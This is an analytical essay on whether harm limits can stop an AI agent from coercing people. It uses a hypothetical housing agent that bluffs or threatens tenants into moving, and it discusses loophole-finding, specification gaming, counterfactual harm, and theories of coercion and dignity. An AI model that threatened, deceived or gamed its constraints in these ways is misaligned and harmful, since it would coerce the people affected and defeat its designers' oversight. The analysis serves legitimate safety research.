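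Capping individual injury at 1 would protect the 59 tenants. If the agent always carried out its threats, it could threaten an injury of at most 1, and 67% of tenants would agree. But it could also bluff by threatening everyone with an injury of 8. If the tenants believed it, the same 94% would agree, and the agent could do nothing to those who refused, so no one in the building would be injured.

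In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, an analysis of how states use threats in war, Schelling writes that the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve". He points out that a kidnapper who returns the victim unharmed after collecting the ransom has still committed a violent crime. He also observes that people often have to demonstrate the power to hurt by using some of it. This is a problem for a bluffing agent, because tenants talk to each other and may notice that nothing has happened to those who refused. But each tenant only has to believe the threat until they sign.

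The designers could respond by counting threatened injury as if it had happened. A threat of severity 8 would then count as 8 whether or not the agent carried it out, and the rule would forbid it. This is a big improvement and goes a long way toward a rule against threats, but it still relies on the injury scale. If the scale covers only bodily and psychiatric damage, threats to withhold a deposit, give a bad reference or tell an employer about unpaid rent score zero, even though most landlords would make these threats more naturally than threats of violence.

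Adding income, housing and reputation to the scale would cover such threats but also legitimate warnings. A landlord who tells a tenant that unpaid rent can lead to eviction is threatening her with the loss of her home, yet she is better off knowing. The rule needs a baseline to distinguish this warning from extortion, which raises the difficulties that formal definitions of harm are meant to solve.

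Even a good scale can miss harm that builds up. Twenty acts at 0.9 each total 18, but a filter that checks them one at a time will allow them all. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommender systems, which can't get a user addicted in a single step but might do so over many. The designers could keep a running total for each tenant, but then twenty polite letters at 0.06 each would come to 1.2, and the agent would have to stop writing. Rounding small scores down to zero would allow the letters, but also any pressure that the agent could divide into small enough pieces.

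### Later, elsewhere and by other hands

A running total of injuries has to start and end somewhere. If the provider records injuries for ninety days after the last contact, an illness that develops in the second year doesn't count. The agent doesn't have to plan this delay, because training never penalizes methods whose damage shows up after the period ends. Extending the period helps, but the provider then has to wait years to find out whether its agent was safe, and by then the agent will have moved everyone out.

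An agent can also spread harm over many people. If each person has a separate limit, it could put a little pressure on a tenant's parents, guarantor and neighbors so that they all press her to leave, without anyone's injury exceeding 1. Limiting the total injury across everyone affected would catch this, but a provider with 10,000 tenants would probably exceed any fixed total through ordinary friction. Dividing the total by the number of tenants would fix that but bring back the average, under which 59 people could suffer severe injuries unnoticed.

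Finally, somebody else can do the harm. The agent might pass a tenant's file to a debt collector, or to another company's AI agent, and get the agreement it wants from her after the recipient has frightened her. If H counts only what the agent does directly, it covers the file transfer but not the intimidation that follows. The designers can extend H to whatever the agent foreseeably brings about, but then they need a way to decide how much of a debt collector's conduct the agent caused.

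The agent doesn't need to work through these routes deliberately. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes the general pattern. When designers forbid the best action, the best one left is often a similar action that works for the same reason but falls just outside the prohibition. According to the entry, this happens only when the system is searching for whatever achieves its goal and the possibilities are too numerous for the designers to check. In tic-tac-toe, a rule against playing in the center leaves no loophole because no other square is almost the center, but forbidding one way of frightening a tenant leaves many similar ways available.

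### Can the designers list every loophole?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that they can't. They accept that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they have found it, but think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. Their theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment well and pursues a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. For the agent to be safe, the objective has to contain a minimum amount of information about what the designers want. In the simplest case, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, the bound is

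bits of information ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ q).

Here p is the chance that the agent can bring about any given outcome, v is how often the designers require a safe result, q is the share of outcomes that are safe, and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far v is from q.

The size of this bound depends heavily on the assumptions. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, the designers want a safe result 99% of the time, and p is one in a million, the bound is about 6.5 million bits, or 0.8 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone photos. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they suppose that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers would need to specify millions or billions.

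The theorem also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good provides no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would remain very large, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. This seems too pessimistic about coercion, because a system that has learned not to threaten people with deportation presumably has some information about whether to threaten them with eviction. The theorem is good evidence that nobody can write out every exception, but much weaker evidence that a system can't learn the general idea.

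*Nearest unblocked strategy* favors listing what a system may do instead of listing exceptions. The housing agent could describe the new flats, arrange visits, answer questions and offer up to a fixed sum. If the permitted messages were narrow enough, it couldn't threaten anyone, but it also couldn't come up with a helpful idea that the designers had missed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot in their model does no damage if it holds constant every attribute its objective omits, or if people keep revising the objective and the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react. The first option is hard to apply to tenants, because the agent would have to know which attributes to leave alone. The second resembles ordinary contracting. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that people often leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting to renegotiate it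 or to have a court fill the gaps. Regular revision would probably improve the housing agent a lot over time, but the tenants it threatened before the first revision would already have moved.

### When the argument fails

The argument applies only to systems that search well. Under the conditions Marklund and colleagues study, simple or random behavior is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than one that does nothing. Developers already limit optimization by stopping training early or by keeping a model close to its starting version, as Safe RLHF does. A housing agent that only rephrases a polite template won't discover extortion. This protection weakens as developers build more capable systems and ask them to solve harder problems.

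Coercion also has to raise the score, and it might not if tenants respond to threats by calling a lawyer or a journalist. A provider could make coercion less likely to raise the score by counting only the tenants who, a month after moving, tell an independent adviser that they moved willingly. That would change the agent's objective but not the injury limit. The agent might then have a reason to influence what tenants tell the adviser, but this is harder than getting a signature.

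Other constraints may already forbid the threats. A rule against lying would stop the agent from bluffing. Combined with a cap on individual injury, it would limit threats of injury to a severity of 1 or less, which neither rule would do alone. The agent could still make honest threats about deposits and references unless another rule, perhaps housing law, prohibited them.

Injury might also track coercion closely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* includes a case in which the measure stays informative however hard the system optimizes it. If every effective threat caused distress that the designers could measure at the time, a limit on distress would also limit coercion. This is more plausible for violent threats than for quiet ones about a reference, and it fails if people give in so quickly that they show little distress.

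### Training for judgment

The most important exception is a system whose values are broader than its written rule, as those of many current models are supposed to be. Askell and colleagues prefer judgment to rules for Claude, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise describes a public framework for how its models should behave. If the training works, such a model will refrain from threatening a tenant because it recognizes that threatening her is wrong, whatever the injury score, and not because of a scalar limit.

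This is a good reply to the claim that the formal argument describes every AI system. If a model's values cover how it gets a tenant's agreement, its U is different, and the more coercive version of an action no longer scores higher. But the reply works only if training produced the intended values, and the evidence on specification gaming is a reason for some caution. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude models gamed the tasks least, but they still gamed them. Explicitly telling models not to exploit particular features of a task reduced the gaming substantially but didn't end it. The Claude models tested were older than Anthropic's 2026 constitution, so the results can't show how well its current approach works.

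Askell and colleagues think clear rules make most sense when errors are severe, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. The judgment of an agent under pressure to get signatures could easily lack that robustness, which is a reason to combine it with a firm rule. A rule against threats would be more useful here than a limit on injury.

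Scalar limits are also still in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same constrained problem as Safe RLHF, but applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer, without retraining it. A company could apply this kind of limit to a model that another company had trained for judgment. The model's judgment would then still offer some protection against threats that the harm score missed.

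The model's reluctance to frighten people would protect tenants less reliably if the housing provider trained the model further on the model's own results. Each tenant who signed would count as a success, including those who signed out of fear, and training would reinforce whatever the model had said to them. Being reluctant to frighten people would then lower the model's score, and the injury limit would not stop training from removing that reluctance.

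## Formal definitions of harm and whether they detect coercion

The housing provider's injury limit failed mostly because of what its scale left out. One repair is to drop the list of injuries and ask whether the agent's actions made the tenant worse off. The most widely accepted definition of this kind is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The account doesn't require bruises or diagnoses, so it could in principle cover the loss of a home.

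### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. The designers supply a utility function U, which measures how well off the person is, and a default action ā, such as giving a placebo. If the system takes action a instead, the harm is the expected value of

max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}.

Here y is the outcome the person gets, and y* is the outcome she would have got under the default action. Nobody can observe y*, so the system needs a causal model to estimate it. The zero stops gains in some cases from cancelling losses in others.

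Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. A harsh treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so a limit based on the number of deaths would treat them the same. Richens and colleagues calculate a harm of 0 for the mild treatment and 0.1 for the harsh one, because half of the people the harsh treatment kills would have recovered without it.

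They also applied the formula to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, built from trial data. Compared with the dose that had the greatest average effect, a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. But they measured utility only by symptom severity, so a patient whose symptoms improved while the drug made her ill in some other way would not have counted as harmed.

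An objective that scores only actions and their outcomes, without this comparison, can look safe in training. But Richens and colleagues proved that there is always some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a system with that objective will choose needlessly harmful actions, even if its developers retrain it. The learned cost score in Safe RLHF is an objective of this type. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is, so it is a better argument for building in counterfactuals than for expecting a particular system to fail.

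### Comparing with a default utility

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, a standard level of well-being. Under its definition, an action harms someone if her outcome falls below this level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

They use a theory of actual causation to test for causes, and illustrate it with a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't, so by a simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. The theory lets an analyst hold some facts fixed, including the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. Given that fact, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed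 him.

The same problem would arise if several AI agents pressured one person. Suppose one agent frightens a tenant into leaving on Monday, and another would otherwise have done so on Tuesday. If we simply compare what happened with what would have happened without Monday's threat, the threat made her no worse off. Richens and colleagues have a more general formula that handles such cases by following particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues do not explain how to choose the paths.

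The default utility is meant to separate harming people from failing to help them. On this view, a diner in the United States who leaves no tip harms the waiter, because waiters there depend on tips and almost always get them. The same diner would do no harm in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that the default can vary, and say that reasonable people can disagree about it.

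In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they extend the definition to degrees of harm. If d is the default utility, o the actual outcome and o′ the outcome of an alternative, the harm is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

using whichever alternative gives the largest result. They warn against simply adding up harm across people, and suggest a penalty when some group suffers much more than the average. The groups have to be listed in advance, but the list could include every small set of people. In the housing example, such a penalty would register the 59 badly injured tenants whom the average concealed.

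The two definitions disagree about the treatments for the fatal disease. Richens and colleagues find that the mild treatment harms nobody and the harsh one harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues find that they harm 16% and 20%, because they compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment, and take being cured as the default. The mild treatment leaves 20% of patients to die, and four fifths of those would have survived the harsh one, which gives 16%. The harsh treatment kills 20% of patients, and all of them count as harmed, including those the disease would have killed.

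Beckers and colleagues also object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This is a serious problem for a constraint that forbids all harm. If the harsh treatment were the only one available, the constraint would rule it out, and half the patients would die instead of a fifth. The objection has less force against the method Richens and colleagues recommend, which subtracts the harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the person's utility. The harsh treatment then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3.

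The default action raises a more serious worry about coercion, because a system that takes it can never count as doing harm. If the provider used standard practice among landlords as the default, and most landlords threatened their tenants, the agent's threats would count as harmless.

The rival definition is harder to compute. In the worst case, the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small. That is plausible for a model of a car crash, but less so for a model of a conversation about someone's home, job and family.

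### The tenant who moves under threat

Suppose the housing agent also helps tenants with repairs and benefit claims. It tells one tenant that it will stop helping her unless she moves out, and she moves. She values her health at 5, the agent's continued help at 5 and her home at 3.

| | Health | Help | Home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no threat | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| The agent threatens her and she moves | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
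| The agent withdraws its help | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

If utility counts only health, her utility is 5 in every row and the harm is 0, whatever the default. Designers might well choose such a utility function. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) explain that the field of system safety has worked for decades to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment, and that governments and researchers have only recently begun to question whether this is enough for AI.

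If utility counts everything and the default is to make no threat, the harm is 13 − 10 = 3. If the default is to withdraw the help, she would have had 8, so the same threat counts as a benefit of 2 and not as a harm. The definition based on a default utility also gives a harm of 3 when the default is 13 and no harm when it is 8. Whether either definition detects the coercion therefore depends on the utility function and the baseline, which both definitions leave to the designers.

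A designer could innocently choose withdrawing the help as the default, though it may seem strange. The counterfactual comparative account compares what happened with what would have happened without the act, and they could easily read this as "without the system". A tenant who never had the agent would have her health and her home, worth 8. With that baseline, the agent could use threats to take anything worth up to 5 from her without any harm under the formula, and a more useful system could take more. Theories of coercion based on entitlements avoid this by using what she has a right to as the baseline, but that requires a moral judgment that no causal model can supply.

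The designers also decide which alternatives to include. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car avoids a stationary vehicle by steering into a safety fence, which injures the driver, Bob. The manufacturer had given the car only one other option, doing nothing, which would have injured Bob more seriously. Under their definition, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. If the model also includes alerting Bob, and he is right that he could have steered clear, the harm becomes strict. A housing provider could similarly excuse threatening a tenant by modeling only one alternative, withdrawing the help outright. Adding a polite request to the model would remove that excuse.

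Even with a full utility function and a sensible baseline, these formulas measure what the tenant lost, not how the agent got her to move. If the provider gave her another flat worth 3, she would end up with 13 and the harm would be 0, although she had moved only because of the threat. If the new flat were worth 4, the threat would count as a benefit. The designers could add her freedom to decide where she lives to her utility, which would probably be an improvement. But to score it they would need a test for coercion, which they had hoped the definition of harm would provide.

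### Baselines for people who change

Carroll and colleagues discuss the baseline problem for manipulation. The simplest baseline is the person's initial state, so any significant change counts as harm. This would count the threatened tenant as harmed, but also a neighbor who was delighted to leave. People change without being manipulated, and many of the changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed.

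Other researchers therefore try to estimate how people would have changed naturally, for example how their preferences would have shifted without a recommender system. This makes sense for a news feed, but in the tenant's case the absence of the system gives the baseline of 8, against which the threat counts as a benefit.

Manipulation can also change the utility function. If the agent spends months running down the tenant's home until she values it at 0, she loses nothing by moving under her new values, though she still loses 3 under her old ones. A default utility can shift too. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medication keeps him stable without curing him. If he has become used to his condition, they think it is a reasonable default, so continuing the medication does him no harm. That seems right for the patient, but if a tenant's default fell in the same way after months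 of neglected repairs, a system could reduce the harm it registered later by treating her badly first.

### Inferring a system's own view of harm

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observing a trained system's behavior can't settle whether it already regards its threats as harmful, so a developer can't rely on such observation to avoid these choices. They assume that the system acts as if it had an internal model of the world and chose whatever the model rated best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it is observed. Even then, different models can fit the same behavior but differ on the harm.

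In the harsh treatment example, a trial could establish that half of untreated patients survive and that the treatment kills a fifth of those who take it. The share of patients harmed could still be anywhere from 0 to 20%, because nobody knows whether those killed by the treatment would have survived without it. Two systems could prescribe the same treatment even if one assumes that all of those patients would have died anyway and the other assumes that they all would have lived.

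Bellot and colleagues emphasize that behavior can still narrow the range. Suppose the provider ran an experiment in which 60% of tenants agreed to move when the agent merely asked, and 94% when it threatened them. Then between 34% and 40% of tenants would agree to move only under threat. Any system whose model correctly predicted these results would have to put the share in that range. The theorem rules out an exact figure, but the provider could tell from the range that the threats were working.

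Researchers can also ask a model to compare harms directly. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses such comparisons to estimate a model's scale of harm. The items include threatening to reveal someone's minor embarrassing mistake, threatening to reveal a private affair, and disabling a hospital's patient-monitoring system for an hour. Putting coercion on the same scale as sabotage is useful, but the two threats differ in how damaging the secret is, while both describe the demand only as "a demand". A model could therefore rank the two threats as intended by considering the threatened damage and ignoring the coercion.

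### Is a complete definition possible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can completely specify harm, whether through explicit rules, learned preferences or more data. The central theorem comes from the paper's first version, which Young revised a year later. Let O be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and S the specification given to the system. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the classification is before anyone consults the specification, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is

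I(O; S) < H(O).

Young sketches a proof that a specification of harm cannot be perfect. The premise is that the truth about harm is external to the specification, so it contains information the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine that truth completely, which contradicts the premise.

The first step assumes the conclusion. If the truth contains information that the specification lacks, some uncertainty remains after consulting the specification, which is all the theorem asserts. Being external isn't enough to show that the specification lacks information, since a photocopy of a phone book is external to the original yet contains every number.

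*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) restates the theorem with the condition that H(O) is above zero. The condition is necessary because a specification can't miss information when there is none to capture. This version also relies on the data processing inequality, which holds that processing a signal can't add information about its source. That inequality prevents a specification from capturing more than H(O) but not from capturing exactly H(O), so the gap remains unproved.

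Young suggests measuring the gap by having people label cases. If the labels for 1,000 medical triage scenarios had an entropy of 0.8 bits and a system captured 0.4, the system would miss half the information in the labels. This would show that one system was incomplete, but not that all systems must be. Young also treats the 0.8 bits as a sign of disagreement, but the entropy would be about the same if everyone agreed on every label and about a quarter of the scenarios were labeled harmful.

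Young's argument from ambiguity, which the first version presents as a conjecture, is more convincing. "Harm" can mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, and if people and cultures weigh these differently, no single specification can match everyone's view. Young also describes a robot that follows all its rules but causes psychological harm. Its defenders reply that its classification of harm never included psychological harm. The housing provider could defend its agent in the same way.

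There are good reasons to doubt that any definition of harm is complete, although the theorem doesn't prove that none is. Incomplete definitions can still differ greatly in quality, which Young measures by the ratio of I(O; S) to H(O). If 10 of 100 actions cause injury, 10 coerce someone without injury and 80 are harmless, a rule that flags only the injuries has a ratio of 0.37. A rule that also flags nine of the ten coercive actions has a ratio of 0.89.

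The ratio alone isn't a safe way to judge a rule. A rule that flagged every harmless action and allowed every harmful one would score a perfect 1, because reversing its verdicts would give the right answer every time. The ratio also covers only a fixed set of cases, whereas an optimizer would search for more cases like the one coercive action that the better rule missed.

Young responds to incompleteness by proposing systems that act cautiously when they are uncertain about harm, with added hardware that limits their speed, force and reach whatever the software does. Caution could help the tenant if the system detected that it was uncertain whether threatening her would be harmful. The hardware limits would help her much less, because they could stop a robot from shoving her but not an agent from sending her a message.

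## Coercion, dignity and capability as limits in their own right

If the housing agent threatens a tenant and she moves to a flat as good as her old one, she has suffered no harm under a formula that compares outcomes. A rule against coercion would forbid the threat wherever she ended up living. Other rules would protect her control over her own body and property, her dignity, or her ability to live in ways she values. Each of these rules would forbid some treatment that injures nobody, but each requires a judgment about what people are entitled to, which medical evidence cannot settle.

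### Threats, offers and entitlements

Most recent philosophy of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* simplifies his account to six conditions. P coerces Q not to do A if and only if

- P aims to keep Q from choosing A;
- P communicates a claim to Q;
- according to the claim, P will respond to A by bringing about something that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing it;
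- Q finds the claim credible;
- Q does not do A;
- Q refrains partly to make P less likely to bring about that result.

In the tenant's case, the action A is staying in her flat. None of Nozick's conditions mentions injury, and P doesn't have to be willing to carry out the threat. A cap on injury allows an agent to bluff, but under these conditions the bluff coerces every tenant who believes it and leaves because of it.

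Nozick's conditions cover only coercion that succeeds, but a filter has to judge a message before anyone answers it. Kiener notes that many theorists drop the success requirement when they are interested in what the coercer does, and a filter's designer should drop it too. Nozick also left out physical force, but that omission matters less here because an injury threshold may detect such force.

A harder problem is that threats and ordinary offers both have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell threats from offers, Nozick compares the outcome the person likes less with a baseline of what normally happens. Someone who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm, so the robber is threatening her. A travel agent is only making an offer, because people who don't pay for a vacation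 normally don't get one.

"Normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's example, an owner who regularly beats a slave promises to skip the next beating if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the slave is entitled not to be beaten at all. When the two baselines diverge, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted preferences to settle every case. But most people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off customers who don't pay their bills seems to coerce them.

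A test for coercion that uses usual practice as its baseline is as easy to exploit as a formula for harm that does the same. Suppose the housing agent charges every tenant a monthly "disruption fee" that nobody owes, and after a year offers to waive it for anyone who agrees to move. By then the fee is usual practice, so the threat to keep charging it counts as an offer. If the baseline were what the leases allow, it would still count as a threat.

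Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) defines coercion partly in terms of entitlement. He considers a proposal coercive if it meets two conditions. The first is that refusing would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, which usually means that the proposer would violate her rights. The second is that she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener frames the second condition as whether she is entitled to give in. For example, she may damage a car to save her arm, but she may not kill a person to save her flowers.

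The second part suits a court deciding whether to cancel a contract or excuse a crime, and Wertheimer developed his theory from such decisions. It suits an AI system much less well, because it would allow the agent to make any wrongful threat that a reasonable tenant would dismiss. In a building with 1,000 tenants, some would probably give in anyway. The second part is another severity threshold, although it measures pressure instead of injury. A designer would do better to use only the part about entitlement.

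That part still doesn't cover blackmail. Kiener describes someone who threatens to report another person's crimes to the police unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting a crime violates nobody's rights, so some philosophers also count a threat as coercive when its consequence has no proper connection with the demand. Under this addition, the agent would not be allowed to threaten to tell the tax office about a tenant's undeclared income unless she moves, but it could still mention her unpaid rent when discussing that rent with her.

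People can also lose their acceptable alternatives before anyone proposes anything. David Zimmerman imagines an employer who prevents anyone from building a boat to leave an island, then offers a destitute islander a job that pays barely enough to live on. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, but the encyclopedia suggests that any coercion lies in stopping the boats. A check that covers only the offer will miss that earlier act. If the housing agent canceled a tenant's repairs in March and made her a generous offer in June, the checker needs the record of the cancellation as well as the offer.

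Joel Feinberg went further and held that an offer can coerce someone even if the person making it did nothing to cause her situation. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a poor woman's child to have life-saving treatment only if she sleeps with him. Feinberg was surely right that something is badly wrong here, but a rule this broad might also stop the agent from offering money to a tenant in debt, who may want it more than anyone else in the building.

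Other philosophers avoid baselines. According to Kiener's summary, Anderson (2010) argues in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* that one person coerces another by using a large difference in power to limit what the other can do. On this view, a police officer who orders a man to drop his gun coerces him just as a robber would, and whether the officer is justified is a separate question. The bleedingheartlibertarian blog post *Are Markets Coercive?* objects that if coercion is everywhere, the concept can't pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism, and proposes judging coercion by degree. That would bring back a threshold. Still, a developer can easily check an agent's power in advance by listing what it controls, such as door locks, deposits, references and benefit claims, and can then take away whatever the agent doesn't need.

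To check an individual message for coercion, a system has to work out what the agent wants, what will happen if the person refuses, who controls that consequence, and whether she is entitled to avoid it. The wording often shows what the agent wants and threatens. Entitlement is harder to determine, although leases, credit agreements and employment law settle it in many ordinary cases. Some threats never appear in a message. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) describes an older person who accepts unwanted monitoring at home because she knows that the relative who installed it might otherwise stop helping her.

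### Wrongs that harm nobody

A man enters a stranger's house without permission, takes a nap in her bed and leaves. She never finds out, and nothing in the house has changed. Arthur Ripstein uses this case against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. The nap harmed nobody, but Ripstein thinks the state may punish it. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), he instead proposes a "sovereignty principle" that protects each person's independence in her own affairs. Under this principle, the man wronged the homeowner by using her bed for a purpose she hadn't agreed to.

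Ripstein's argument doesn't apply directly to AI systems, because Mill's principle limits what a state may forbid, while a harm constraint limits what an AI system may do. His example still applies, since an assistant with access to a tenant's phone could read her diary every night and never use what it learned. Neither an injury threshold nor a comparison of outcomes would count this as harm.

Edwards gives the best reply in *Harm Principles*. He accepts that the nap was harmless. But a defender of the harm principle can hold that the state may outlaw a type of conduct if doing so would probably prevent harm, whether or not each instance does harm. Edwards compares a world that bans all trespass with one that bans only harmful trespass. Where harmless trespass is legal, some people will enter houses they wrongly believe are empty. Some owners will spend more on security, and others, who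 can't afford to, will enjoy their homes less. Banning all trespass would probably prevent these harms, so the harm principle permits the ban.

Critics object that this gets the reason wrong. Hamish Stewart argues that such a principle would justify a law against rape by the harm that allowing rape would do to others, not by the wrong done to the victim. This is a strong objection if the principle is meant to explain fully why such acts are crimes. It matters less to a designer, because the reply still gives even someone who cares only about harm a reason to forbid harmless threats as a class. An agent allowed to threaten people whenever it predicts no harm will sometimes predict wrongly, and tenants who know this will be wary of everything it writes. *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* concludes that neither harm nor sovereignty gives a valid principle for criminal law, though each contains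 part of the truth.

A sovereignty rule is fairly easy to check where it concerns access, because a system can log whose permission it had to open a file or a door. But the rule wrongly blocks entry in emergencies, such as when a pipe bursts and nobody can reach the tenant for permission. It is also less useful against threats. An agent that threatens to stop helping a tenant with benefit claims doesn't touch her body or property, so the designer still has to decide whether she was entitled to the help.

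### Dignity

Immanuel Kant distinguished things, which have a price and can be replaced by something of equal value, from persons, who have dignity and can't be. He concluded that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. In one of his examples, a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is really doing, because the plan depends on the lender not knowing. A threatened tenant knows what the agent is doing, but her agreement means little because the agent has made refusing so bad for her. Kant's principle therefore rules out both deception and coercion, whether or not the person ends up worse off.

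Jeremy Waldron, who objected to giving interrogators an exact limit, developed a more legal account of dignity in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012). Dignity used to mean the standing of a noble or someone in high office, and Waldron argues that modern law is an attempt to give everyone that high rank. Rank comes with fairly definite entitlements, so a checker has more to look for under his account than under Kant's. For example, people of standing can expect a hearing before they lose something important. An agent that decides a tenant must leave and ignores her objections fails on that point, even if it is polite and never threatens her.

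Dignity also covers humiliation, which need not coerce or injure anyone. The European Court found the birching of Anthony Tyrer degrading without requiring a lasting injury. If an agent mocked a tenant's spelling whenever she wrote to it, a rule against coercion would not forbid this, because her home, income and options would be unaffected.

Critics usually complain that "dignity" is too vague to apply. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the BMJ in 2003 that it is a useless concept in medical ethics because it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. She has a point about many uses of the word, but the mocked tenant keeps her autonomy and her treatment still seems wrong. It is correct to say that the agent failed to respect her as a person, but that is no more precise than appealing to her dignity.

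Protecting dignity can also mean overriding people's own choices. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on "dwarf-tossing" on the ground of human dignity, although Manuel Wackenheim, whom customers threw, wanted to keep his job. A system that enforced someone else's idea of his dignity would have put him out of work. Some indignities are also worth accepting. Edwards gives the example of being frisked at an airport, which is usually "a harmless indignity". A rule against every indignity would forbid frisking, so the rule would have to cover only serious ones. That would require a threshold for degradation, which European judges had trouble setting.

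A developer could train a checker on people's judgments of what is degrading, but the checker would reproduce their disagreements. The checker could more reliably forbid a list of specific practices, such as insults, sexual remarks and threats to expose someone's secrets. The list would be incomplete, but it would still forbid much that an injury threshold allows.

### Capabilities and their thresholds

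Under the capability approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed, how well off people are depends on what they are able to do and be. A library's books are no use to someone who can't read or has no way of getting there. London and Heidari, both at Carnegie Mellon University, turn this approach into a formal model of how AI systems affect people.

They describe each way a person could live as a list of the things she would do and be, and write b for one such list. Q is the set of all those open to her, given her resources, her abilities and the society she lives in. Nussbaum named ten central capabilities to which everyone is entitled, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. The model sets a minimum for each, and together these form a threshold vector θ. Q* is the part of Q that meets every minimum.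 For someone whose Q* is not already empty, an interaction is permissible only if, afterwards,

Q*′ ≠ ∅.

That is Condition 1: it must leave her at least one way of living above every minimum. Condition 2 protects what she values. A function v rates each option separately on each of her goals, and M(Q, v) contains the options that no other available option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Condition 2 requires that

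for every b in M(Q, v), there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b) on every goal.

London and Heidari present both conditions as necessary, so an interaction that meets them may still be wrong.

Rating each goal separately matters in the case of the tenant whom the agent threatens to stop helping unless she moves out. Suppose her three goals are health, help and home, rated in that order. Before the threat she can have (5, 5, 3). Afterwards she can leave and have (5, 5, 0), or stay and have (5, 0, 3). Each option leaves her worse off on one goal, so the threat violates Condition 2. Extra money or better health wouldn't change this, because a gain on one goal can't make up for a loss on another, as it could with a single utility score. But if the agent also provides a new flat that she rates at 3 or more, Condition 2 is satisfied, even though she moves under threat.

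London and Heidari treat coercion as a separate wrong, which they identify without relying on the two conditions, and define it much as Nozick and Wertheimer do. One person coerces another by using force, or by threatening to make her options worse, to get her to choose from a restricted set of options, without an independent right to restrict them. This definition would cover the tenant with the new flat. Their examples include ransomware, which locks people out of their files until they pay, and job sites that demand sensitive personal data in return for access to openings.

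In their model, a deceiver gets someone to choose what the deceiver prefers by shaping the information available to her, such as by hiding an option or making one look worse or less feasible than it is. Domination is broader. The dominating party has enough power over someone's information or circumstances to get the choice it wants regardless of her values. A platform that decides what voters see could dominate them without threatening them or saying anything false, and neither an injury threshold nor a rule against threats would cover that.

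Their treatment of paternalism is stricter than it looks. In one example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong subway train and his friend drags him off. The friend was justified because he knew where the man wanted to go, the man was unaware of his mistake, there was no time to tell him, and the means were proportionate. If any one of these conditions is missing, the interference is unjustified. An agent that pressures a tenant to leave a damp flat for the sake of her lungs fails the test because it could tell her about the damp instead.

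### Exploiting the capability model

London and Heidari write that they don't currently intend anyone to automate compliance with their model. They offer it as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and expect serious ethical and technical problems if anyone tries to put it into code. So it isn't a fault in their work that an optimizer could exploit the conditions, but a developer who wants something better than an injury threshold might well be tempted to use them.

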